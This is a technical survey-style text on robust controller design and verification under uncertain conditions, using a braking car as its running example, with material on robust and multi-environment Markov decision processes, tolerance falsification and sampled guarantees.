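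The safety controller is faulty because it checks only one period, or one second, ahead. It intervenes only if the car could pass the obstacle in that time at its greatest allowed acceleration. Suppose the car is stationary 1 metre from the obstacle, its greatest allowed acceleration is 2 m/s² and *b* is 3 m/s². The car can travel at most 1 metre in the next second, so the controller allows a request to accelerate at 1.8 m/s². A second later the car is 0.1 metres from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 m/s. To stop in that distance, it would have to brake at 16 m/s², which is more than tyres can manage even on dry asphalt.

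A real car would hit the obstacle, but the model applies the assumption again in every period. At 1.8 m/s the assumption requires a gap of at least 0.54 metres, which rules out every case in which the obstacle stays where it was. The proof therefore covers only cases in which the obstacle has moved at least 0.44 metres further away, and in those the car can still stop. Selvaraj and colleagues proved this faulty controller safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion. The prover made no mistake, but the assumption, which the designer meant to limit where new obstacles appear, also constrained an obstacle that was already there.

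The repair by Selvaraj and colleagues adds a test of the loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every period preserves. From every state that satisfies the invariant, the assumptions must allow the obstacle to stay where it is. The faulty proof used the weak invariant that the car has not passed the obstacle. The state with a gap of 0.1 metres satisfies this invariant but fails the test. A stronger invariant, that the gap is always at least *v*²/(2*b*), passes the test. The faulty controller does not preserve this stronger invariant, so the proof correctly fails.

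Assumptions can also be too strict to test the controller. In another example, Selvaraj and colleagues assume that the driving software never requests an acceleration that would move the car further than its braking distance in one period. The same faulty safety controller then passes, because the assumption rules out the situations in which its fault would matter. If the assumptions contradict one another, no behaviour satisfies them all, and every requirement becomes provable. A designer who keeps adding assumptions until a proof succeeds should therefore check that some difficult cases remain.

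### Weaker assumptions and weaker promises

One way to make a specification more demanding is to relax its assumption but keep its commitment, which Pandya and Wakankar call hard robustness. The relaxed assumption might let the original fail at most *k* times in the last *b* steps. Suppose the car's detector takes ten readings a second and the proof allows it to miss three in any ten. In the worst case the misses are consecutive and delay braking by 0.3 seconds, which adds the same 7.5 metres to the stopping distance as waiting for several radar detections. In return, the guarantee still holds when the detector occasionally misses a reading. After a bad spell, the controller must also meet its commitment again once enough old failures have dropped out of the count. This relaxation does not suit grip, because a wet road is usually wet at every step.

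A controller has to handle more conditions as the assumption about its environment gets weaker, and if the assumption is too weak, no controller can meet the commitment. Pandya and Wakankar advise designers to choose the weakest assumption for which some controller can still meet it.

Beyond that point they propose soft robustness, which means meeting the commitment as often as possible whatever the environment does. Their program finds all the choices that satisfy the hard part, then keeps those that meet the commitment most often, on average, over a fixed number of future steps. Sometimes the best choice is to break the commitment now to keep it later. They tested the method on a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which device may use a shared connection. Soft robustness greatly increased how often the commitment held under random inputs that were independent from one step to the next.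 Rain at one step makes rain at the next more likely, so an average of this kind could be a poor guide to performance on a road that stays wet.

Another option is to promise less when conditions are worse. D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2014), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, arrange several environment models in a stack, each with its own goal and controller. Their example is a warehouse robot:

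- The top tier promises to keep delivering complete orders. It assumes that every product is eventually in stock, that the storage slots report their contents correctly and do not jam, and that the robot moves reliably.
- The middle tier promises to keep delivering orders with at least one product in stock, and needs only one working slot.
- The bottom tier promises only to move supplies into storage, and assumes only that the robot can travel reliably between the supply area and the slots.

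The framework adds a tier below these with no assumptions and no guarantees. When something happens that a tier's model rules out, the system drops to the tier below, and it can try to move back up later.

Dropping to a lower controller works only if its guarantee is still achievable at that moment. D'Ippolito and colleagues therefore allow each controller only actions that the controllers below it would also take. This restriction is needed even when the higher goal implies the lower one, because two controllers may pursue the lower goal in incompatible ways.

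This rule restricts the robot even in good conditions. In *Robust Degradation and Enhancement of Robot Mission Behaviour in Unpredictable Environments*, D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues applied the stack to a robot that surveys five regions of a city. In the most realistic model, the robot's movements are unreliable, and if it sets off for region 3 it may arrive in region 4 and be damaged. The bottom controller therefore never sends it to region 3. The controllers above must do the same, so the robot avoids region 3 even while its movements are reliable.

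The running example has a similar trade-off. Suppose the car detects obstacles at 60 metres, and the top tier guarantees that it will stop in time if μ is at least 0.8. If the lower tier guarantees the same for a μ of 0.5, the car can never exceed 21.9 m/s, even on a dry road, and the top tier adds nothing. If the lower tier guarantees only that any impact will be slower than 13 m/s, the car can travel at 25 m/s, because on a wet road with a μ of 0.5 it would hit the obstacle at 12.6 m/s. The designer has to decide whether such a guarantee is acceptable before deciding how fast the car may go on a dry road.

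Ciolek, D'Ippolito and colleagues later brought the idea to automated planning in *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)* (2020). Until then, designers in that field could specify only one set of assumptions and one goal.

### Tolerance in the stopping example

A designer can also take a finished controller and ask how much the environment can change while the controller still meets its requirement. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers Against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) calls this range the controller's tolerance and defines it formally. A list of parameters δ describes the conditions, with the value δ0 in the design conditions. The tolerance is the largest set Δ of values such that the controller meets the requirement for every δ in Δ. With a guarantee, the designer instead starts from a set of conditions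 and checks whether the controller is safe in all of them.

For the car, solving the stopping-distance formula for grip gives the answer directly. A car that starts to respond when the gap is *G* stops in time if

μ ≥ *v*²/(2*g*(*G* − *v*τ))

With a gap of 60 metres at 25 m/s, the limit is 0.67, so a car designed for a μ of 0.8 tolerates a 16% loss of grip. Slowing to 20 m/s lowers the limit to 0.41. Responding at 100 metres, still at 25 m/s, lowers it to 0.36. For the controller that waits until the gap is 52.3 metres, the limit is 0.80, so it tolerates no loss of grip.

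When two parameters can change, the tolerance is a region of combinations, and a separate limit for each parameter can misrepresent it. For example, the cautious controller at 25 m/s is designed for a μ of 0.8 and a detection distance of 100 metres. It fails below a μ of 0.36 if only the grip changes, and below 52.3 metres if only the detection distance changes. A μ of 0.5 and a detection distance of 60 metres are both within these limits, but the car crashes when they occur together.

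Finding the nearest point at which the controller fails is more informative. If the losses of grip and detection distance are each measured as a fraction of the design value and combined by Pythagoras' theorem, that point is at a μ of 0.61 and a detection distance of 65 metres. The combined change is 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the loss of grip alone and 0.48 for the loss of vision alone. The result depends on how the changes are scaled, and a designer who expected vision to vary more than grip would scale them differently.

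### Changes that no parameter describes

Some shifts are new events rather than new values of a known quantity. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) represents them as added transitions in a model with a finite number of states. A transition means that a particular action can lead from one state to another. In a crude model of the car, hard braking might lead from "close and fast" only to "stopped". On a wet road, the model gains a transition for hard braking from "close and fast" to "sliding".

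Meira-Góes and colleagues define a deviation as a set of transitions added to the environment. They can ignore deletions, because removing transitions only removes behaviours and cannot make a safe system unsafe. A controller tolerates a deviation if the requirement still holds in the enlarged environment. Its safety envelope is the set of the largest deviations it tolerates.

An envelope may contain several deviations, because two changes can be harmless separately and dangerous together. If poor grip and poor vision were the only possible changes for the cautious car, its envelope would contain two deviations, one with only poor grip and the other with only poor vision.

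A program can find the envelope by checking every possible set of extra transitions and keeping the largest safe ones, but the number of sets doubles with each transition. A small factory model with six states and three actions has 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 possible transitions. Seven already exist, which leaves 101 that could be added and 2¹⁰¹ sets, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Meira-Góes and colleagues therefore turn the search into a synthesis problem, because choosing which extra transitions to permit so that the system never reaches an unsafe state resembles choosing which actions a controller may take. The main complication is that a transition may be harmless early in a run and harmful later, but the program must permit it throughout the run or not at all, because the environment's set of transitions is fixed.

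They applied the method to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses, several of them fatal. The nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses Enter, waits for the machine to be ready and presses "b" to fire. The machine must never fire X-rays unless a component called the flattener is in place. Standard verification finds the machine safe as long as the nurse follows this sequence. The envelope shows that the machine is also safe if the nurse presses Enter repeatedly. However, this envelope is strictly smaller than that of the Therac-20, another machine they modelled. The difference exposed the Therac-25's software bug, and once they fixed the bug in the model, the two envelopes were the same.

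Most of the transitions in such a search are physically impossible, such as a machine that produces parts from nothing. Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, ask a large language model to list the plausible ones from the formal models and a description of the system in ordinary English. A conventional program then checks every combination of the listed transitions. They tried two language models on three systems and judged by hand which of the listed transitions were feasible:

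| System | Possible transitions | GPT-5.2: listed (feasible) | Claude Sonnet 4.5: listed (feasible) | Listed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory cell | 108 | 18 (16) | 26 (14) | 14 |
| Therac-25 | 64 | 9 (6) | 21 (8) | 6 |
| Communication protocol | 2,048 | 16 (10) | 168 (60) | 5 |

The program finished on all three systems with GPT-5.2's lists. It found that the Therac-25 is unsafe if the nurse can select electron mode and then choose again, which matches the fault behind the real accidents. With Claude's longer lists, the program timed out after 24 hours on the factory cell and the protocol.

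The guarantee covers only the transitions on the list. For the protocol, Claude listed 60 feasible transitions, only five of which were also on GPT-5.2's list, so GPT-5.2 must have missed at least 55. Shih and colleagues consider their results comparable to those of the full analysis, and newer language models may produce better lists, but the method does not check that a list is complete. Both methods also add transitions only between states already in the model, so neither can represent the flooded dip under the railway bridge, which needs a new state.

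### Searching for the smallest change that breaks a learned controller

Exact methods like these are impractical for a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, usually in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues look for failures instead of computing the whole tolerance. Their method, which they call tolerance falsification, searches a given range for a change of parameters that makes the controller violate its requirement. They focus on the smallest such change because they expect small changes to be more common in practice.

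In one benchmark, a simulated car must stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit. Two parameters scale the effects of its steering and speed commands. The program scores each run by how close the car came to breaking a limit, and a negative score means it broke one.

The search has two layers. The inner layer holds the parameters fixed and looks for the run with the lowest score. The outer layer uses these scores to choose which parameters to try next, favouring small changes that produce negative scores. Both layers use an evolutionary algorithm, which generates a batch of candidates and concentrates the next batch around the best ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested a heuristic that compares the worst run under the changed parameters with the worst run under the design conditions. They reasoned that if a controller is overfitted to its training simulator, its behaviour will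 change more as conditions move further from those in the simulator.

For comparison, they adapted existing falsification programs to search over parameters and runs in a single layer. Every method had three attempts at each benchmark, with a budget of 10,000 simulations per attempt. The table gives the distance from the design conditions to the nearest failure that each method found:

| Benchmark | Single layer | Two layers | Two layers with heuristic |
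|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car driving in a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car between boundaries | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | could not run | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The distances are normalised and each benchmark has its own parameters, so the distances are comparable between methods in a row but not between benchmarks in a column. The two-layer search found a closer failure than the single-layer search wherever both ran, and the heuristic improved the result in four of six cases.

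A search that finds no failure proves little. For the lunar lander, the single-layer search found no failure in three attempts, although the controller failed at a distance of only 0.020. Every figure in the table is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure, because a longer search might find a closer one.

The argument that small changes are more likely than large ones is also doubtful for weather. Rain tends to reduce grip and vision together, so a large combined change could be more common than a small loss of grip in clear air. Zhang and colleagues plan to try other measures of distance, and a useful one for rain would account for which changes tend to occur together.

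### Choosing a controller for its tolerance

If designers can measure tolerance, they can also try to maximise it. Suppose a car has to stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. At each step the controller corrects a fixed multiple of the current offset, and then a gust pushes the car sideways by up to ε metres. If the controller corrects half the offset, the effects of successive gusts can add up to ε + ε/2 + ε/4 + …, which approaches 2ε, so over a long drive the car tolerates gusts of up to 0.5 metres. The tolerance is greatest, at 1 metre, when the controller corrects the whole offset, because then only the latest gust matters. If it corrects one and a half times the offset, it overshoots and the limit falls back to 0.5 metres.

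In *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025) search for the controller settings that give the largest ε for which a system meets its requirement over a fixed number of steps, under every sequence of disturbances no larger than ε. They obtain exact solutions for linear systems with linear controllers. For nonlinear systems, they optimise against a random sample of disturbance sequences, which gives a probabilistic guarantee.

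The exact version does not limit how strongly the controller can act, although on a wet road that limit is the main difficulty. The sampled version can include a limit, but its disturbances still describe poor grip awkwardly. If the predicted braking is 0.8*g* and the car achieves only 0.5*g*, then after a 0.1-second step it is travelling 0.29 m/s faster than predicted. An ε large enough to cover this error also covers an equal error in the opposite direction at every step, so the designer has to allow for sequences of errors that poor grip would never produce.

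*Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (Ait Si, Girard and Saoud, 2026) starts from an existing symbolic controller, which a program has computed on a grid of states, as in the slower of Nilsson and colleagues' two methods. While computing the controller, the program produces a series of sets of grid cells that the controller must keep the system in or move it into. For each cell and action, the new method measures a margin, which is how far the predicted next states lie inside the relevant sets. If every disturbance is smaller than this margin, the program would have produced the same sets, so the original controller still works.

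The margin can differ from cell to cell. A car may tolerate a large error deep inside its safe set but almost none near the edge. The method covers four kinds of requirement: staying in a set, reaching one, eventually remaining in one, and returning to one repeatedly. It preserves only what the particular requirement needs, so its margins are larger than those of an earlier general-purpose method.

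### Whether optimisation uses up tolerance

Optimising a controller for one set of conditions can leave it with little tolerance for others. With a μ of 0.8 and a view of 60 metres, the fastest safe approach speed is 27.0 m/s. At that speed the car needs all the available grip, so any loss of grip causes a collision.

A famous result in control theory concerns a less obvious case, in which the optimum doesn't lie at a hard limit because the designer sets none. A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller is optimal for a linear system with normally distributed noise when the penalty grows with the square of the errors and of the control effort. A filter estimates the state from noisy measurements, and the controller multiplies the estimate by fixed gains. Engineers measure its tolerance partly by its gain margin, the range of factors by which the real effect of a command can differ from the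 modelled effect before the system becomes unstable and errors grow without limit.

A controller of this type that measures the whole state directly has a guaranteed margin and remains stable even if its commands have only half the expected effect. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that no margin is guaranteed when the controller has to rely on a filter.

The proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Let *m* be the real effect of a command divided by the modelled effect, so that *m* = 1 means the model is exact. Let *q* be the weight the designer gives to errors in the state and σ the strength of the noise disturbing the system, and define *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ). The system can be stable only if

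1 − (*d* + *f* − 4)/(2*df*) < *m* < 1 + 1/(*df*)

As *q* and σ grow, both limits on *m* approach 1. When *q* and σ are both 1,000, *m* has to lie between 0.972 and 1.0009. The filter predicts the effect of every command as if *m* were exactly 1, so when *m* differs from 1, the state estimate is wrong and large gains amplify the error. In this example, it is more dangerous for commands to have slightly more effect than predicted than slightly less. A learned certificate can also fail on a road with more grip than the designer assumed, as well as on one with less.

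Venkataraman and Seiler reproduced the result in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* without giving the learning program the equations. They converted Doyle's system to steps of 0.1 seconds, for which the optimal controller tolerates values of *m* from 0.9802 to 1.0007. Their simple form of reinforcement learning tried 100,000 random controllers and kept the one with the best reward. That controller's cost was 8% above the optimum, and it tolerated values from 0.963 to 1.006, so it would be unstable if the real commands were 1% more effective than in training.

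In this example, adding more random disturbance during training made the margins smaller. The disturbance acts on the system from outside, whereas an error in *m* changes how the system responds to the controller. Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the commands in training by a random factor, which they varied by up to 50% in either direction. This is a simple way to design for a set of conditions. Widening the range increased both the average margin and the cost.

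Doyle's result shows that optimality alone does not guarantee any tolerance, but many optimal controllers may still have plenty. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design. In the counterexample, the same noise drives both state variables, which is unusual. If the noise enters only alongside the command, engineers can recover most of the lost margin by designing the filter for much stronger noise than they expect. Other optimal controllers do have guarantees, including those that measure the whole state and some nonlinear ones that Tsitsiklis and Athans (1983) studied in *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators*.

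These margins also concern stability, which is different from avoiding a collision. A stable car can brake smoothly and still stop ten metres too late to avoid hitting a lorry. The learning experiment used controllers with only four adjustable numbers, so it shows that controllers trained by reinforcement learning can have the same problem, but not how often large neural networks do.

Venkataraman and Seiler's other example suggests that a controller can sometimes gain tolerance with little loss of performance. They modelled a flexible aircraft, for which the optimal controller has a cost of 0.0072 and tolerates errors of less than 1% in the effect of its commands. They ran the random search 100 times without varying the commands in training. The resulting controllers had costs between 0.0076 and 0.0087, at most about a fifth above the optimum. The least tolerant could handle errors of only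 about 1%, but the most tolerant would remain stable with commands 28% weaker or 39% stronger than the model predicted.

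## One controller for all conditions

A robust controller meets the requirement in all of a chosen set of conditions. A designer can start with that set and look for such a controller, instead of measuring the tolerance of a finished one. A robust controller needs no rain sensor or estimate of grip, because it has to work in every condition in the set.

### The worst condition in a set

Let Θ be the set of conditions and *J*(π, θ) the performance of controller π in condition θ, such as its probability of avoiding a collision. A robust controller solves a max-min problem:

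max over π of [ min over θ in Θ of *J*(π, θ) ]

The inner minimum is a given controller's result in its worst condition, and the outer maximum is the best of these worst results across all controllers. The order matters because the designer fixes the controller before anyone knows the condition. If the designer knew the condition in advance, they could choose a different controller for each condition, and the worst result would be at least as good.

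Suppose the friction coefficient μ can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8 and the car detects obstacles at 60 to 100 metres. Less grip and a shorter view both make stopping in time harder, so at any speed the worst condition is a μ of 0.5 with a view of 60 metres. The fastest safe speed in that condition is 21.9 m/s, and a car that never exceeds it can stop in time in all the other conditions too.

The worst condition is sometimes harder to find. For example, a dry road requires a longer gap than a wet one when the following car brakes gently for comfort. Grand-Clément (2026), in notes also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, includes a small model whose worst case lies strictly inside the range of possible values. Testing a controller at the extremes of a range therefore does not generally prove that it is safe between them.

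### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process has the same states, actions and rewards as an ordinary one, but each action has a set of possible transition probabilities instead of exact values. An imagined adversary, which the literature calls nature, picks the probabilities in the set that are worst for the controller.

Suppose hard braking can lead to one of three states. The second column below gives the controller's guaranteed chance of avoiding a collision from each state, and the third gives the range of probabilities for reaching that state.

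| Next state | Chance of staying safe | Possible probability | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 1.0 | 0.70–0.95 | 0.70 |
| Still rolling | 0.9 | 0.04–0.25 | 0.10 |
| Sliding | 0.2 | 0.01–0.20 | 0.20 |

Suilen and colleagues describe a quick way to find the worst case. The method first gives every next state its lowest probability, and these add up to 0.75 here. It then distributes the remaining 0.25, starting with the most dangerous state. Sliding gets 0.19, which brings it to its upper limit, and "still rolling" gets the last 0.06. The guaranteed chance of staying safe after hard braking is then 0.70 × 1.0 + 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.83. With the most favourable probabilities it would be 0.988.

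For each state, a program does this for every action and keeps the one with the highest guaranteed value. The new values change the calculation for earlier states, so the program repeats the process until the values converge.

This method, like Iyengar's result, relies on an independence condition called rectangularity. In the strictest version, the adversary chooses independently for every pair of state and action. In a looser version, it chooses independently for each state, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state may be linked. The name comes from geometry, because any permitted width of a rectangle can go with any permitted height.

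An ordinary controller can choose its action in each state separately, so a program can work through the states one at a time. Grand-Clément explains that the rectangularity assumption helps because it gives the adversary the same freedom. Finding the worst case for a fixed controller then means solving an ordinary Markov decision process in which the adversary's "actions" are the transition probabilities. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, in general, the two kinds of rectangular set are the only ones for which this state-by-state approach works.

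### What independence costs

Real weather affects the states together, but a rectangular model treats each state separately. Suppose a drone passes an obstacle on its left and then one on its right. A steady wind from the right gives it a 10% chance of hitting the first obstacle and no chance of hitting the second. A steady wind from the left swaps these chances. The chance of a collision is 10% in either wind. A rectangular model lets the wind reverse between the obstacles, so its worst case is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

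The loss can be much larger over a whole flight. In *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2024) compared methods for controlling a drone that must avoid obstacles and reach a target in uncertain wind, using 200 sampled wind conditions. When they replaced these samples with an independent range for each transition probability, the resulting controller guaranteed a success probability of only 0.065. When they instead optimised a controller by treating each sampled wind as a whole environment, it achieved at least 0.195 in all 200. It took almost 24 hours to compute, compared with about four minutes for the first controller.

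Assuming rectangularity does not make the controller more cautious for the stationary obstacle, because low grip is the worst case at every speed and distance. An adversary that could change μ at every step would still keep it at 0.5. The assumption does make the controller more cautious than necessary when different states have different worst conditions, as they do for the drone, or when the controller could have learned something from a condition that stays the same.

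The reward a controller can guarantee also depends on whether the adversary sees the controller's action before choosing the probabilities. Suilen and colleagues give an example in which the two actions in one state share an uncertain probability. The controller can guarantee an expected reward of only 55 if the adversary sees the action first, but 75 if the adversary has to commit first. Rain does not respond to a driver's choice of pedal, so assuming that the adversary sees the action first can be too pessimistic for weather.

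### One unknown environment that stays fixed

A multi-environment Markov decision process keeps the links because one complete environment, such as "dry road" or "wet road", applies for the whole run. The controller does not know which of the listed environments it is in.

Memory then becomes valuable, because past results are evidence about the present environment. In an example from Grand-Clément, a controller repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, depending on a fixed setting that the controller can't observe. Without memory, the controller gets its best guaranteed average by tossing a coin each time, because favoring either action would earn less under one of the settings. This earns 5 on average over ten choices. A controller with memory can toss a coin for the first choice, then repeat that action if it earned the reward and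 switch if it didn't, which earns 9.5 on average under either setting.

A controller sometimes needs more than one observation to identify its environment. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pack of 52 cards with one missing. A player trying to name the missing card may look at the top card and reshuffle as many times as they like. Each card they see rules out the environment in which it is missing, so a player who waits until 51 different cards have appeared succeeds with probability one. In the guessing game with three cards, by contrast, no draw rules out either environment.

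Most evidence about a road's condition is inconclusive. For example, a short skid is more likely on a wet road than on a dry one, but it can happen on either.

### Safe in every environment or safe on average

In *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, Raskin (2026) distinguishes two readings of the requirement. The controller has to meet it in every listed environment under the universal reading, but only on average under the prior reading.

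The readings can give different answers when the requirement allows some risk, as in this invented example. A car can drive normally or slowly past a hazard. Driving normally has a collision risk of 0.001 on a dry road and 0.2 on a wet one. Driving slowly has a risk of 0.001 on both. The requirement is a risk of at most 0.01, and the designer believes that 10% of roads are wet.

Before it reaches the hazard, the car can test the road with a brief touch of the brakes. On a wet road, the test wrongly gives the result "dry" 5% of the time. If the car drives normally after one "dry" result and slowly otherwise, its risk on a wet road is

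0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.01095

The wet-road risk of 0.01095 is just over the limit, so the rule fails the universal reading. Averaged over all roads, the risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01095 = 0.002, well within the limit. If the car has to get two "dry" results before it drives normally, and the tests are independent, both results are wrong on only 0.25% of wet roads. The wet-road risk then falls to 0.0025 × 0.2 + 0.9975 × 0.001 = 0.0015, so the rule passes both readings.

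| Rule | Risk if dry | Risk if wet | Average, 10% wet | Universal | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive normally | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0209 | fails | fails |
| Drive normally after one "dry" result | 0.001 | 0.01095 | 0.0020 | fails | passes |
| Drive normally after two "dry" results | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | passes | passes |
| Always drive slowly | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | passes | passes |

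Under the prior reading, a controller can pass even if it is very dangerous in a rare condition. If only 4% of roads were wet, a car that always drove normally would have an average risk of 0.009 and would pass, even though it would collide on one in five wet-road trips past the hazard. People who live in a rainy town would bear most of that risk. The universal reading prevents this, but it gives a one-in-a-million condition as much weight as an everyday one.

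Raskin reports a theorem that the best performance a controller can guarantee in every environment equals the best average performance under the least favourable prior. A designer who does not trust any estimate of how often it rains can therefore look for the estimate that makes the problem hardest. For the one-test rule, that estimate is that every road is wet.

Randomness can also help under the universal reading. If the car drives normally with probability 0.9 after a single "dry" result, and slowly otherwise, its wet-road risk falls to 0.00996, just inside the limit, with no second test. Under the prior reading, a controller with enough memory never needs to randomise. An engineer may still object to a guarantee that depends on a random choice, because nine times out of ten the car still acts on the single test.

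The calculation for two tests assumes that their errors are independent, which might not be true if both tests take place on the same dry strip under a bridge. If the second test misclassifies half of the wet roads that the first one misclassifies, the wet-road risk is 0.006 instead of 0.0015. The rule still passes in that case, but if the second test always repeats the first one's mistake, the risk returns to 0.01095.

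The tests also help only if road conditions stay the same. In a rectangular model, the adversary could make the road dry during both tests and wet at the hazard. The test results would then be useless, and the only acceptable rule would be to drive slowly everywhere. A designer who models the road as fixed gets a car that can drive faster, but its guarantee assumes that rain doesn't start between the test and the hazard.

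### How hard the problems are

The models also differ in how much computation they need. A problem solvable in polynomial time remains manageable as the model grows. Nobody knows a method for NP-hard problems that is fast in every case, and researchers generally expect PSPACE-complete problems to be at least as hard. No program can solve every instance of an undecidable problem, however long it runs. The table combines results from Suilen and colleagues, Raskin, and Chatterjee and colleagues. In the first three rows, rewards count for less the later they arrive. "Convex" means that any mixture of two permitted sets of probabilities is also permitted.

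| Model | Question | Difficulty | What the best controller may need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, every state and action independent, convex | How well does a given controller do in the worst case? | Polynomial time | Neither memory nor randomness |
| Robust, every state independent, convex | The same | Polynomial time | Randomness |
| Robust, not rectangular | The same | NP-hard | Memory and randomness |
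| Multi-environment | Can one controller succeed with probability one in every environment? | PSPACE-complete | Memory |
| Multi-environment | Can it reach a given probability of success in every environment, to within a small error? | Solvable in exponential space, and NP-hard even for two environments | Memory and randomness |
| Partially observable, in general | Can it reach a given probability of success, to within a small error? | Undecidable | Unlimited memory |

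Finding the best controller can be harder than evaluating a given one. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that, even with full independence, a fast general method for deciding whether a robust controller can reach a given reward would also solve parity games in polynomial time. Whether parity games can be solved that quickly was a long-standing open question when the paper appeared. But a standard method runs in polynomial time if the rate at which later rewards lose value is fixed.

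Raskin describes an algorithm for achieving success with probability one in every environment. It adds to each state the set of environments still compatible with what the controller has seen, which produces an ordinary Markov decision process. Observations can only remove environments from this set. The difficulty comes from the number of possible sets, which can reach 2*ⁿ* for *n* environments. This is manageable for two environments, but if the road may be wet or dry, the tyres new or worn, the sensor window clean or dirty and the time day or night, there are 16 combinations and up to 65,536 sets for every original state. When the number of environments is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

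The table's last two rows differ because the hidden environment never changes under the prior reading. The controller's knowledge is then a list of probabilities, one for each environment. As evidence accumulates, at least one probability approaches zero, and the program can drop that environment with a small, known loss of accuracy. In a general partially observable process, the hidden part of the state can keep changing, so what the controller has learned may go out of date and no such shortcut exists.

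### Guarantees from sampled conditions

So far the designer has had to write down every condition. For wind or rain that may be impossible, but the designer may be able to sample conditions by testing on different days. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, derive a guarantee from such samples. One of their examples is again a drone that flies past obstacles in wind whose strength and direction vary. The method has four steps:

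1. Sample 600 wind conditions and divide them equally into a training set and a verification set.
2. Use the training set to produce one controller.
3. Record up to a million flights in each verification condition. From these, calculate a range for every transition probability, wide enough to contain the true value with high confidence, and find the controller's worst success probability within the ranges.
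4. Promise the lowest success probability from the 300 verification conditions.

For the drone, the guaranteed success probability was 0.71. Schnitzer and colleagues proved with 99% confidence that the chance of meeting a new wind condition in which the controller falls below this is at most 2.7%. When they tested the controller in 1,000 new conditions, it fell below 0.71 in 0.3% of them.

The guarantee contains three probabilities. The 0.71 applies to flights in a single wind condition, where random gusts determine whether the drone arrives. The 2.7% applies to the wind conditions, a few of which may be worse than promised. The 99% applies to the sampling, because an unlucky set of 300 conditions might have missed the bad ones. Even with this guarantee, a particular flight in a particular storm may be unsafe.

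Such a bound comes from the chance of sampling no bad conditions. If a share ε of all conditions is bad, the chance that *N* independent samples include none of them is (1 − ε)*ᴺ*. With 300 samples, this chance falls to 1% when ε is about 1.5%, so a designer who sees no bad condition in 300 can say with 99% confidence that the share is at most about 1.5%. The bound for the drone is higher, at 2.7%, because Schnitzer and colleagues know the success probability in each sampled wind only from recorded flights. To lower the bound on ε to 0.1% with the same confidence, the controller would need to pass in about 4,600 sampled conditions.

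A designer can also ignore the worst few samples and promise better performance at a higher risk. Ignoring the five worst winds gives a bound on the risk of 5.2%, and ignoring the ten worst raises it to 7.5%.

The bound's main weakness is that it holds only if new conditions come from the same distribution as the samples. Suppose a firm samples its weather in a dry region where heavy rain falls on 1% of days. A controller that fails on all of those days can still satisfy a 2.7% bound. If the firm then sells the drone where heavy rain falls on 20% of days, the controller may fail on 20% of days. More generally, if no condition is more than *k* times as common in operation as in the samples, the risk is at most *k* times the original bound. But the bound does not cover conditions that could never have appeared in the samples.

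The samples also have to be independent, and 300 flights in the same rainy week are closer to one independent sample than to 300. In practice, a million flights per condition would come from a simulator, so the guarantee would cover only the simulated drone in simulated wind.

### Searching more than 100,000 environments

In rain, a car's controller usually has to act in an unknown environment with an unclear view of the car's own state. Finding the best controller for such problems is undecidable in general, so Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) look for a good one in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*. Their controller has a fixed number of memory states and learns both how to act and what to remember.

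In their introductory example, an agent crosses a small grid while the wind pushes it south. It can't see its position, only whether its current row contains an obstacle, and the obstacle may be in any of three places. Each collision costs 100. These are the average results of four controllers:

| Controller designed for | Obstacle in place 1 | Obstacle in place 2 | Obstacle in place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
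| Place 1 | 0 | −105 | 0 |
| Place 2 | −13 | −2 | −220 |
| Place 3 | −1 | −970 | 0 |
| All three places | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Each specialised controller does well in its own environment but averages about one or more collisions with the obstacle in at least one other. The robust controller avoids this and loses at most 2 points in any environment.

The method alternates between two steps. First, a verification program finds the environment in which the current controller does worst. Then the training program makes ten small adjustments that improve the controller in that environment. Improving the controller in one environment can make it worse in another, so when time runs out, the program keeps the best controller it has found.

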